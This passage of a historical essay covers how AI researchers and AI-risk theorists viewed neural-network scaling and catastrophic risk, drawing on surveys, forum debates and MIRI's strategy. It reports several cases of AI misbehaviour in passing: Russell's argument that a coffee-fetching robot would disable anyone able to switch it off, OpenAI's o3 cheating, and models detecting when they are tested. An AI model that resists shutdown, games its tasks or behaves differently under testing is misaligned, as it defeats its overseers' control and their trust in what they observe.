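- Experts had invested their careers in AI's benefits, and some took any talk of risk as an attack by people who feared technology.
- Time spent on distant dangers was time away from current projects.
- Nobody had a technical framework for studying the problem rigorously.

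Russell thought the main obstacle was the lack of a framework. He suggested that about a dozen researchers go on a retreat for a week or two to start building one, and expected useful results to take a few years. He thought government science agencies were unlikely to pay for the work until then. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Steinhardt co-wrote two years later, partly provided such a framework.

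Russell's reasons explain how a field could neglect a real danger, but they do not show that the danger was real. His colleagues also had a more respectable reason to neglect it, because they thought the technology was too far off. Russell thought this had been a better excuse five or ten years earlier, before progress sped up.

### Ng and LeCun

Ng gave the most quoted version of that excuse in an interview that Robohub's *The case against killer robots* reposted on 27 February 2015. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, which might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, once people had settled there. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* also records his point that translation programs had processed far more parallel text in English and Chinese than any person could read, yet still translated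 much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

He repeated the comparison for years. In March 2016, he was worried about unemployment instead, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016). A year later, he told an audience at Stanford that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" job losses, and that he saw "no clear path" to sentient machines (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

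Ng's observation about translation was good, and Amodei still finds it puzzling that models need so much more text than people do. The Mars comparison is weaker because it assumes that the danger is centuries away and that people will have time to deal with it when it gets closer. Most of Ng's colleagues expected human-level machines much sooner. Sentience is also irrelevant, because the classic argument does not require it.

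Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* lists Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, among the signers of the January 2015 open letter that called for AI safety research. But he rejected the idea that machines would want power. In September 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that evolution gave people their drives to survive and dominate, and that a machine would have no such drives unless somebody built them in.

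Russell argued in reply, in a Facebook debate soon afterwards, that even a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee would have a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. They disagreed partly about whether engineers would notice and repair bad objectives. LeCun expected that they would, while Russell thought some omissions would be hard to see until it was too late.

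### The 2016 survey

Ng, LeCun and Russell were famous, so their views may not have been typical. The best evidence on other researchers before GPT-3 is a survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016 they invited 1,634 people who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They did not reveal the survey's topic in the invitation, and 352 people (21%) replied.

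Respondents imagined a world in which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and gave probabilities, totaling 100%, for five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median answers favored good outcomes over bad ones, with 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". These medians add up to only 80% because each was calculated separately.

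About 48% of respondents thought society should give more priority to research on minimizing AI's risks, and 12% thought it should give less. But this category was broad. In a later edition of the survey, it included policy research and work on making algorithms easier to interpret, so someone could support it without worrying about extinction.

The most revealing questions were about Russell's argument that a system will do exactly what its objective specifies, and not what people want. 11% thought this was not a real problem, and 70% thought it was at least moderately important. But 63% considered it less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in the field, and about 8% considered it more valuable. Most respondents thought the problem was real but could wait, a view much closer to Ng's than to Christiano's.

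Nearly four in five of the people invited to take the survey did not respond. Respondents averaged about 2,700 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with about 4,500 citations and 11.1 years for a sample of non-respondents, so the survey somewhat under-represents the most established researchers. Among respondents, neither citations nor seniority predicted when a person expected human-level machines, but respondents and non-respondents could still have differed in their views on risk.

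### How the answers changed

Horowitz's team surveyed researchers again in late 2019, after GPT-2. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz 2022) reported even odds of human-level machines by 2060, almost the same forecast as in 2016. Grace's team repeated its own survey in 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues 2024) compared the results.

| | 2016 | 2023 |
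|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 15% |
| Even odds of machines better at every task | 2061 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Wanted more priority for safety research | 48% | 70% |
| Rated Russell's problem more than moderately important | 39% | 54% |
| Thought it harder than other problems in the field | 33% | 57% |

Nearly all of the shift toward expecting powerful AI sooner came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. Yet over the same year, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. In 2023, 55% still thought people's concerns about AI's future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

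One explanation is that many of them had not studied the case for danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine-learning experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety.

Critics have suggested that worried people were more likely to fill in Grace's surveys. Grace replied in *FAQ* that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median 5% chance of extinction or something similar. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but the figure is still imprecise. In a related study, college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The surveys show that most researchers would not rule out disaster, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely it is.

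### GPT-2 and the accusation of hype

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Many researchers were scornful. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work impossible to reproduce. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University considered the model a product of mainstream language research and so saw little point in withholding it. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own full-size copy, months before OpenAI released the original.

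The critics objected more to secrecy and publicity than to scale. Branwen wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-2's skill with language "had surprised everyone". But researchers who thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of one model had reason to discount its next warning.

### Whether GPT-3 disappointed people

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in late May 2020 with no blog post or press campaign. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen wrote that the consensus was "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". That is nearly the title of a post by the blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2. In the post, nostalgebraist called GPT-3 just a bigger version of GPT-2 and complained that it did only fairly well on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests.

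Other people were disappointed for different reasons than the blogger. *GPT-3 paper review*, posted on a forum for deep-learning practitioners, criticized the paper rather than the model. It objected that the paper was long but left out basic information, such as how OpenAI had divided the training among its machines.

Other researchers admired GPT-3. Geoffrey Hinton joked that extrapolating its "spectacular performance" suggested the answer to life, the universe and everything was 4.398 trillion parameters. (That number is 2⁴², and the answer in Douglas Adams's novels is 42.) By July, after OpenAI had let some people try the model, Sam Altman was complaining that it was overhyped. In December the GPT-3 paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the two conferences whose authors Grace had surveyed.

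Marcus and Davis (2020) made a more serious criticism, concluding that GPT-3 did not understand what it was writing about. In August they published a list of its failures, including a story in which a lawyer whose suit was unfit to wear went to court in a bathing suit. GPT-3 also could not work out where a person's clothes were after a trip to the dry cleaner's, a question Marcus had already put to GPT-2.

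Branwen's claim is plausible for the first few weeks but too strong for the whole year. His essay suggests that opinion changed so fast because the standard tests barely measured the new model's flexibility. People who only read the paper saw modest gains in scores, while people who used the model saw it write jokes and computer code. Branwen himself had expected a smaller model and had begun to think that the gains from scale were shrinking.

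### Sceptics of scale and risk, 2023 to 2026

Most of the field did not accept the strong scaling hypothesis after GPT-3. In 2022 Branwen still called scaling a minority approach that most deep-learning researchers ignored or disliked. In March 2025, AAAI published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* reported that 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Russell, who had feared AGI for longer than almost anyone in the field, had never expected larger networks to be enough to produce it. He agreed with the majority and said the vast investments in scale had always seemed to him "misplaced".

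These doubters still thought compute mattered. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 what would have slowed the previous decade's progress most, respondents pointed to a smaller fall in the cost of computing, and thought halving the progress in algorithms would have mattered less. Someone who credits compute with past progress but expects AGI to need new ideas holds something like the weak scaling hypothesis. Opinion has probably changed since then because AI has advanced. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that its panel's expectations of AI's impact rose over the nine months to spring 2026.

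The most important converts to concern about AI risk are Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to TIME, both abruptly changed their minds in 2023 and predicted human-level AI within five to twenty years. Hinton had already told the New Yorker in 2015 that he expected governments to use AI to terrorize people, but he did not expect human-level machines before 2070. His view changed mainly on how soon they would arrive.

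Ng and LeCun are still skeptical that AI will cause a catastrophe. In 2023 Ng accused large technology companies of playing up the danger of extinction to get regulations that would hurt their competitors, and in 2025 he called AGI overhyped. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds models of the physical world, because he thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. He still dismisses the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

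Their view has become less common. Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (September 2026) that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". Two months later, Sandle described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

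## How AI-risk theorists received them

Most machine-learning researchers accepted neural networks and doubted the danger. The AI-risk theorists had no doubt about the danger, but their most influential writer, Yudkowsky, thought little of neural networks. People still argue about what he had against them, partly because they run together three different claims:

- **Ability:** neural networks will not reach general intelligence.
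- **Safety:** they may reach it, but nobody will be able to make them safe.
- **Speed:** working on them brings the danger closer.

The ability and speed claims are in tension, because if networks are a dead end, work on them is mostly a harmless waste of time.

### What Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 and 2008

In a 2007 post about originality, Yudkowsky mocked people outside AI who offered neural networks as a revolutionary idea. He wrote that the idea was three decades old and there was "still no general intelligence". In November 2008 he made his fullest argument in *Failure By Analogy*, comparing neural networks to early flying machines that copied birds' flapping wings and did not fly. He thought networks trained by backpropagation resembled a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and that even a closer likeness would not be a reason to expect intelligence.

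He then imagined someone who counts the signals crossing the brain's synapses each second, buys a computer that does as many operations, and waits for intelligence to emerge. This person can't justify the figure without mentioning the brain. Moravec's forecasts relied on this kind of comparison. Legg's did too, in part, though he also thought that researchers would need the right algorithms.

In *Failure By Affective Analogy*, posted the same day, Yudkowsky wrote that builders who only hope their AI design will work will fail, while those who know it will work might succeed. He wanted a higher standard for safety, under which the evidence would force the builder to believe that the AI was safe. A post that December, summarized by MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, called it a common mistake to try to create intelligence without understanding what it is.

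In these posts, Yudkowsky mainly criticizes a bad reason for confidence, which does not show that the confidence was misplaced. He even praised a running robot controlled by about twenty artificial neurons, because its builders knew what each one did. But he also doubted the method itself, telling a commenter that he was "no fan of neurons". In an online debate, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard pressed him to say whether reinforcement learning would fail to produce intelligence or fail to produce friendliness. Yudkowsky answered that, on his model, it was not adequate for intelligence. DeepMind would later combine reinforcement learning with neural networks.

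Yudkowsky (2008) made the safety claim in the same period, in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He called neural networks opaque and noted that their inventors had not been thinking about long-term safety. His "Friendly AI" would have to preserve its goal exactly while rewriting itself many times. He feared that the field would end up with powerful, public techniques that could be combined into a dangerous AI but were useless for a safe one "without redoing the last three decades of AI work from scratch". This implies the speed claim, since every improvement to such techniques makes that outcome more likely.

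One commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* objected that reasoning from a thing's inner workings usually does no better than comparing it with similar cases, because it leaves so much room for bias. The brain is also useful evidence about neural networks, since it proves that some network of simple units can be intelligent, though not that anyone can find a way to train one.

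Yudkowsky's rule has predicted poorly what neural networks can do, since GPT-3 worked without the understanding the rule calls for. GPT-3's success does not refute the rule as a safety standard, and no laboratory has met that standard with a large network.

### Whether MIRI bet against deep learning

A LessWrong commenter who had long favoured neural networks wrote that MIRI had bet heavily against deep learning and lost badly. Around 2021, a MIRI staff member agreed that it had bet against deep learning, in two senses. Yudkowsky had not expected neural networks to matter much, and thought that some method other than neural networks or old-fashioned logic would reach milestones such as mastering Go. MIRI had also judged that nobody could align deep learning as it stood, so it looked for an approach that would be easier to align. It expected to fail but thought the attempt worthwhile.

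Most of MIRI's other statements were versions of the safety claim. In 2013 its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, said that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", a design very different from one built for safety from the start. *MIRI's Approach* traced much of the risk to people building systems they did not fully understand, and gave deep networks as the example. (A deep-learning advocate replied that the demand for theoretical foundations came from an older computer science concerned with exact solutions.) Soares's 2018 complaint about opacity repeated the safety claim.

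Those who searched for an alternative assumed that there was one to find. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends that assumption. It argues that people once wrongly thought chemistry and physics could never explain life, so it would be rash to say that nobody can understand intelligence. This is a good reason to think that understanding is possible, but not that it will arrive before somebody trains an AGI without it.

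Gwern Branwen defends Yudkowsky's record, arguing that his main objection was always that networks were inscrutable, and that his mistake was about timing, which nearly everyone except Legg also got wrong. In 2008 even the most enthusiastic researchers had little more to show than success in a contest to recognize handwritten digits. Another defender argued that the networks that later succeeded were different from the ones Yudkowsky mocked, and needed faster computers and new designs.

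A critic answered that the question was which line of research deserved hope, since nobody had ever disputed that the existing programs fell short of AGI. The critic collected Yudkowsky's remarks from those years and asked whether they were more likely to come from a person who expected neural networks to work or from one who did not. They read more like the remarks of someone who did not.

Yudkowsky has since conceded part of this. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2023, he said he had not thought that stacking more layers of transformers, the design behind GPT models, would lead all the way to AGI. He said GPT-4 was "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, Yudkowsky said yes. His answers show that his doubts about what neural networks could do lasted long after 2008, though they concern only how far transformers would go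 and don't show that he thought every neural network was hopeless.

MIRI's forecast was therefore wrong. MIRI also failed, as it had expected, to find a method that would be easier to align. Its prediction that large networks would be too opaque to align is still unresolved, and people who say that MIRI lost its bet often treat this prediction and the forecast as the same claim.

### The conversation with Amodei in 2013

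On 27 October 2013, a year after a deep network won ImageNet, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three critics of MIRI's strategy. They were Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt; and Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. In the transcript, which MIRI (2014) published the following January, Yudkowsky said of neural networks, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt replied that they were "the hottest thing around". When Yudkowsky brought up deep belief networks as something different and better understood, Steinhardt told him they were just rebranded neural networks.

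Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put a neural network into a safe AI if a company like Google built one that could see as well as a person. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to, as long as the learning algorithm was well understood and the network supplied information rather than making decisions. He was much more worried about running the algorithms of the day on a computer the size of the moon. So his safety claim applied to networks that chose actions, above all actions that changed the system itself, and not to every use of a neural network.

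They disagreed more sharply about goals. Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy because that is its only way to make them smile. It behaves well in 10,000 trials, then becomes powerful enough to fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. Amodei found it strange that a system with a detailed model of people would have such a brittle goal. Yudkowsky answered that the AI understood the difference between smiles and happiness, and that its programmers had misunderstood the AI. Later evidence favours him on this point, since OpenAI's o3 did not misunderstand its users when it cheated. Amodei also suggested that badly designed systems would mostly fail before they could threaten the world, and o3's cheating was easy to catch.

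Steinhardt then said that they might be disagreeing about whether an AI would be a utility maximizer at all. Yudkowsky said that an AI could begin as "a big soup of heuristics" and later turn itself into something with a utility function. Steinhardt disagreed and suspected that Amodei did too. Amodei replied, "Yeah." Although the reply is only one word, it is better evidence of his early views than his 2026 essay because he gave it before he had worked in AI. It doesn't show how much he feared catastrophe at the time.

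MIRI's 2014 summary of the disagreements includes another, about how to get academics working on a safety problem. Amodei and Steinhardt thought a plain-English description was enough, because academics are trained to make problems precise. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to solve a problem at least halfway before handing it over. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and Steinhardt helped write, described its problems largely in plain English and found many readers. This only partly tested the disagreement, because the paper dealt with practical accidents and Yudkowsky cared most about an AI that rewrites itself.

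The discussion was respectful and quite cheerful. Yudkowsky claimed that, given 200 years, people could build a superintelligence that didn't believe in the number 17, and Karnofsky said it would make a great film. Yudkowsky also complained that people who proposed ways to make AI safe almost never looked for flaws in their own proposals, and Steinhardt told him this was uncharitable. In a follow-up talk with Muehlhauser, according to MIRI's 2014 notes, Steinhardt said that MIRI's bigger problem with other researchers was cultural distance. He would have presented AI safety as the prevention of unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser had once drafted something similar, but some people weren't excited by it.

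Branwen has since said that Amodei's views in 2013 aged badly, because Amodei imagined an AI that would look up answers in a database and reason about them transparently. That is unfair to Amodei, because the description was Steinhardt's guess at how Amodei's views differed from Yudkowsky's. Amodei did think that an AI that only answered questions was fairly plausible, and laboratories have since turned their chatbots into agents.

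### Moravec, DeepMind, OpenAI and AlphaGo

Moravec got the clearest dismissal. In 2021 Yudkowsky called forecasts based on the brain's computing power a trick that never works and said, as an example, that Moravec had predicted AGI for 2010. Moravec's 1988 book has a section headed "human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. Moravec did expect a supercomputer to match the brain's power by 2010, and Yudkowsky apparently thought this committed Moravec to the earlier date. A critic who had argued the point with Yudkowsky found no sign that Moravec agreed.

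AI-risk theorists said little about DeepMind in public. Yudkowsky said in the 2013 conversation that a safe project would need a level of concern "way, way beyond" anything he saw in existing AI projects. He did not name DeepMind or make an exception for it, although Legg had described his fears on LessWrong two years earlier. DeepMind was partly responsible for the silence, since Legg turned down LessWrong's request for another interview after the sale to Google.

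OpenAI's founding in December 2015 drew a more direct response. Scott Alexander's "Should AI Be Open?", the post that Sutskever's 2016 email answered, argued that publishing powerful AI would help careless people as well as careful ones. Yudkowsky later told an interviewer, "I did my crying in 2015", which one LessWrong commenter took to refer to OpenAI.

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. One LessWrong user remembers hearing from someone who had worked at MIRI that the result surprised Yudkowsky. This is hearsay, but it fits what MIRI's staff member said about Yudkowsky's expectations.

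On LessWrong that year, a contributor suggested that Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks, and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach. Wei Dai replied that MIRI would always be at a disadvantage in a race to AGI, because it had little money and had to choose a design for safety while its rivals could choose for performance. He had therefore opposed its doing AI research at all. He knew of only one other approach that anyone had developed much, which was Christiano's. He doubted it would work, but he argued with Christiano about it at length, and Christiano admitted that one of Dai's examples involved a drawback he had not considered.

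The contributor also proposed that MIRI study what modern networks did well and badly, to predict which safety problems would become easier. Wei Dai asked what would happen next, and answered that machine-learning researchers had little reason to trust MIRI's judgement, because it had built its reputation among mathematicians and decision theorists, and that they had every incentive to keep racing for the next milestone. His answer suggests that the theorists were silent about neural networks partly because they believed nobody who built them would listen.

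### MIRI's plan to build a safe AI itself

Some of the theorists who warned about AI also planned to build it. Wei Dai raised this in 2026 in the comments on an essay by Richard Ngo, who had called the early rationalist community "a beacon of intellectual clarity". Wei Dai pointed out that for years MIRI had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team that might include just one philosopher. If Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, he added, it would have been paying for that plan.

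The 2013 transcript partly supports him. Yudkowsky said that civilization was not dealing with the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". He said he had never had much hope of handing MIRI's results to some other project that was about to destroy the world. He thought safe AI would have to come from people who had worked with enough concern from the beginning, though not necessarily "in MIRI's basement".

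Ngo asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016. Wei Dai said he could find no clear retraction until much later, and that Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, had told him it was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. He granted that by 2016 MIRI was turning to a more limited AI that would carry out one task to protect the world from other AIs. His evidence is good for 2013 but weaker for 2016, because for that year it depends on a private conversation and the absence of a retraction.

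Like the laboratories, MIRI relied on a careful group building advanced AI first, a plan Legg had compared to betting on one horse. Amodei wanted OpenAI to be ahead for the same reason, because it would be careful. But MIRI meant to understand intelligence before building it, while OpenAI trained large networks that nobody understood.

Ngo considers this difference crucial because MIRI's plan "failed gracefully", leaving no dangerous machine behind when MIRI did not find the theory it sought. But this was because it failed early. If MIRI had found the theory and built the AI, a few people would have chosen the goals of a self-improving machine, and a mistake in their philosophy could have been permanent.

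## Advocacy and silence about scaling on rationalist forums before GPT-3

The leading AI-risk theorists said little about neural networks. But anyone could post on LessWrong, and a few people argued there or on related blogs that scaling up the networks might be enough. These sites are often called rationalist because their writers want to learn to reason better. It is much harder to establish how many readers agreed but kept quiet.

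### Cannell's essay of 2015

LessWrong's founding essays drew on the view that the mind is a collection of specialized programs that evolved for tasks such as recognizing faces or choosing a mate. In mid-2015 Jacob Cannell told the site's readers in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that this view was largely wrong. He argued that genes supply a learning procedure, a rough wiring plan and some simple rewards, and that the brain learns almost everything else. Besides the rewired ferrets that Legg had cited, he described blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening for echoes. Brain scans show that they process the echoes mostly in areas that normally handle vision.

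Cannell thought deep learning was succeeding for the same reason, because it applied simple learning algorithms to a lot of data on fast hardware. He expected AGI at about the time when engineers could train a network with as much computing power as a brain, and wrote that it "could be surprisingly close". A single graphics chip could already train a network with about 10 billion connections. The brain has about 100 trillion, so matching it would take

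100 trillion / 10 billion = 10,000 chips

which a large organization could afford. One reader, using a slightly higher count of the brain's connections, got 15,000 and asked how much more the trial and error of research would take, perhaps ten or a hundred times as much. Cannell's estimate covers only the hardware for one network of the right size.

Cannell also sided with the economist Robin Hanson in Hanson's old debate with Yudkowsky. Like Hanson, he thought superintelligence would come mainly from huge amounts of knowledge and computing, with new designs adding little. This view is close to the strong scaling hypothesis, the subject of Branwen's essay five years later.

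Cannell's ideas on safety followed from his belief that training data determines what a mind becomes. He proposed raising AIs in simulated worlds without computers, recording their thoughts, and promoting the designs that behaved well to more realistic worlds. The AIs were never to learn they were in a simulation. He kept the utility-maximizer frame, defining his learning machine partly by an initial utility function and having it improve itself to score better on that function. But he expected its adult values to be learned, as a person's are.

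Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* were enthusiastic. One called it "the best case for near AI I've read so far", and another asked why it was not in the site's more prominent main section. The most detailed critic replied that brain regions have much the same jobs in everyone, that damage to one can cause a lasting disability such as face blindness, and that many mammals can do complicated things as soon as they are born. The critic also doubted that deep learning was a good guide to the brain, because it needed a million translated sentence pairs and still translated worse than a person. Cannell answered that a region's job could depend simply on which nerves reach it, and that people often recover from brain damage by relearning.

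Another critic wrote that nobody thought larger networks alone would solve the remaining problems, and that researchers would have to find new architectures to solve them. This critic discussed scaling but rejected it, and that was probably the usual view in 2015.

The best objection to Cannell's safety plan was the question of how anyone could tell from a neural network's records whether it knew it was in a simulation. The plan requires an answer, and the problem has become practical now that some models detect when they are being tested. Readers mostly discussed whether Cannell was right, not whether he should have published. They also wanted to give his essay a more prominent place, which would be strange if LessWrong had a strong taboo in 2015 against arguing that AGI was near and mostly a matter of computing power.

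### Reactions to GPT-2

In February 2019, days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Scott Alexander argued in *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) that a program cannot model language well without modelling the world that language describes. Given one sentence about Legolas and Gimli attacking orcs, GPT-2 had written a story that included Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, which the prompt did not mention. But the story contradicted itself about whether there was one Ring or two and whether Gimli had fought in a battle.

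Alexander thought this was like a dream. He pointed to a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, and in sleep goes on predicting with nothing to correct it. GPT-2 similarly continues from a prompt without checking anything. He admitted that he didn't fully understand the neuroscience, and suggested a simpler explanation, that weak predictors produce both dreams and GPT-2's stories.

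A machine-learning researcher wrote to Alexander that GPT-2 was only a statistical pattern matcher that blended up the internet. Alexander replied in a second post that people also blend their experience, only more finely, and that GPT-2 was worse at it because it was less powerful than a brain. If the difference is one of power, a larger model should close it, so he came close to endorsing scale. He did not forecast what a larger model would do or when somebody would build one.

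Readers of Slate Star Codex were both amused and impressed. One thought GPT-2's essay on the American Civil War read like a student trying to reach a word count. Others pointed out that the prompt had begun "For today's homework assignment", so GPT-2 had succeeded in matching it by sounding like a student.

In the LessWrong post *Implications of GPT-2*, the pseudonymous Gurkenglas went further and proposed using a later version for safety research. If a model could continue a conversation so well that a judge took it for a person, people could ask it to continue an AI safety researcher's conversation. They could then combine many copies in a scheme like Christiano's amplification. Gurkenglas called this a source of superintelligence that "doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers".

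A commenter objected that GPT-2 was itself trained to minimize prediction error. Gurkenglas replied that this described GPT-2's training, not how it chose its words. The commenter still worried that a much more capable model might learn a goal of its own during training. Hubinger and colleagues published their paper on that danger a few months later. So in early 2019 forum writers were already discussing whether a scaled-up text predictor would be dangerous, without assuming that it would be a maximizer.

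They disagreed more about what GPT-2 could do. The same commenter was confident that it could not sort the list 3, 1, 2, 2, then worried that it might succeed because it had seen "2, 3" more often than "3, 2", and proposed asking for the median of 9, 2, 1, 6 and 8 instead. After GPT-3 appeared, someone added to the exchange by pointing out that the new model could do arithmetic without special training in it.

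### Branwen's change of mind

*The Scaling Hypothesis* became the best-known statement of the case for scale, but Branwen had not spent years arguing for scale before writing it. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, a conversation from August 2024, he recalled reading Moravec and Kurzweil in the mid-2000s and being "super skeptical". It seemed ludicrous to him that a supercomputer as powerful as the brain would cause the right algorithm to appear. Yudkowsky mocked the same idea in 2008.

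Branwen kept reading Legg's blog anyway, as part of his interest in LessWrong and AI risk. When a deep network won ImageNet in 2012, he wondered whether it was an isolated success. Over the next few years he noticed that networks, datasets and the number of chips kept growing, and that people kept finding new uses for the networks. GPT-2 made him ask whether he was living in the world that Moravec and Legg had described. He regarded GPT-3 as the crucial test, because such a large increase in size should have achieved little if scaling did not work.

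Branwen's recollection agrees with what he wrote in 2020. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he counted himself among those surprised by GPT-3. He had thought that several large models released since GPT-2, including Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, showed the benefits of size starting to level off. He expected that by about 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 was well past that size, and the benefits had not leveled off.

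Branwen's essay began as an item in his newsletter for May 2020. Two months later he said he had already pointed out, in his newsletter at the end of 2019, how well a theory held by Moravec, Sutskever and a few others had predicted the progress of deep learning. That gives him some claim to have publicized the theory before GPT-3, though he was describing other people's view and still expected it to run into trouble. Unlike Cannell, he became an advocate only after GPT-3. He wrote the essay partly because he was angry that people on Twitter were calling GPT-3 evidence against scaling.

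### A dissenter after GPT-3

The GPT-3 paper disappointed the blogger nostalgebraist, who later accepted much of the enthusiasts' case. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist still disagreed with them about whether an affordable increase in scale would bring a meaningful increase in intelligence. The post suggested that the abilities people mean by AGI might appear only when a model's prediction error is extremely close to the lowest possible value, and that the difference could be too small to measure without far larger tests.

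The 2020 scaling law shows how much depends on this. Ten times the compute cuts the error by about a tenth, but cutting it in half takes

2^(1/0.048) ≈ 1.9 million times

An ability that needs the first improvement could be a year or two away, while one that needs the second might be out of reach. Enthusiasts answered that GPT-3 was plainly smarter than GPT-2, so one affordable step had already worked. That was good evidence that the next step would bring some improvement, but not that it would bring AGI. Progress in later models has supported the enthusiasts' view, though it didn't come from scale alone.

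This was open disagreement from someone who used the models a great deal. Others who did not endorse scaling may also simply have doubted it.

### Four explanations for silence

People who did not publicly advocate scaling before GPT-3 may have feared helping AI developers, feared ridicule, or not believed in scaling. Some may have advocated it only in private, possibly because of one or both of these fears. Different evidence would support each of these possibilities.

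| Explanation | What would support it | Best evidence about the years before GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of helping developers | Drafts or messages that give this reason for holding back | MIRI's 2018 policy on its own research |
| Fear of ridicule | Bolder claims under pseudonyms than under real names | Little from the forums, where Cannell's essay was popular |
| Disbelief | Private forecasts as cautious as public ones | Branwen's account of his own doubts |
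| Views voiced only in private | Dated letters or documents | Amodei's unreleased document of about 2018 |

Branwen did not argue for scaling because he thought it was probably wrong. Fear of ridicule is a less likely explanation, since he writes under a pseudonym and had less to lose than a researcher with a career to protect. He told Patel that the pseudonym's greatest benefit is that people have to read him before they can dismiss him.

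He gave two reasons why others were slow to believe. Many had overlooked the relevant results, such as a 2017 Baidu paper showing that error kept falling predictably as training data grew. Researchers also tend to credit discoveries to insight in their papers, when the discoveries may have come from trying many versions on a lot of hardware, so a researcher who had succeeded by trial and error could think that other laboratories worked differently.

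Ridicule more plausibly deterred people in universities and companies. Legg's job applicants had found talk of AGI bonkers, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* accuses AI researchers of caring so much about respectability that they would say the same things in public whether or not scaling worked. If that is true, their public doubts are poor evidence of what they believed. But Branwen was guessing at their motives, and in the anonymous surveys of 2016 and 2019, most researchers expected human-level machines to be decades away.

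### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

The clearest written evidence of deliberate silence is MIRI's November 2018 announcement. Soares explained that most of the institute's results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because publication would help safety in a specific way.

Soares feared that a better theory of how to aim an AI at a goal might also help people build more powerful ones. He compared two kinds of mathematical discovery. Interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors in a calculation, doesn't make computers faster, so its inventor could safely publish it. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but it helped researchers develop the neural networks that can. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind it would discover.

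Secrecy also changed how its staff worked. Researchers had reported avoiding ideas whose effects they had not had time to consider, and found that they thought more freely when they knew nothing would be shared outside the group. They were describing self-censorship, which the policy was meant to reduce by postponing decisions about what was safe to share. Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit staff, raise money and get criticism from outsiders.

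The secrecy policy did not ban discussion of scale. In the same announcement, MIRI told the public that many people there were "somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent machine learning progress" and considered it at least plausible that AGI was near. Soares also thought that MIRI's theories would be less likely to speed up AGI if existing deep learning was already close to it, as believers in scaling expected, so his argument for secrecy was weakest in that case.

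### What people said after GPT-3

In July 2020 a LessWrong post argued that companies could already afford models far larger than GPT-3, and predicted projects a hundred times its size within months. A moderator promoted the post to more readers, but admitted some concern that it might encourage companies to do what it described. A reader asked what had persuaded the moderator that this was not too dangerous.

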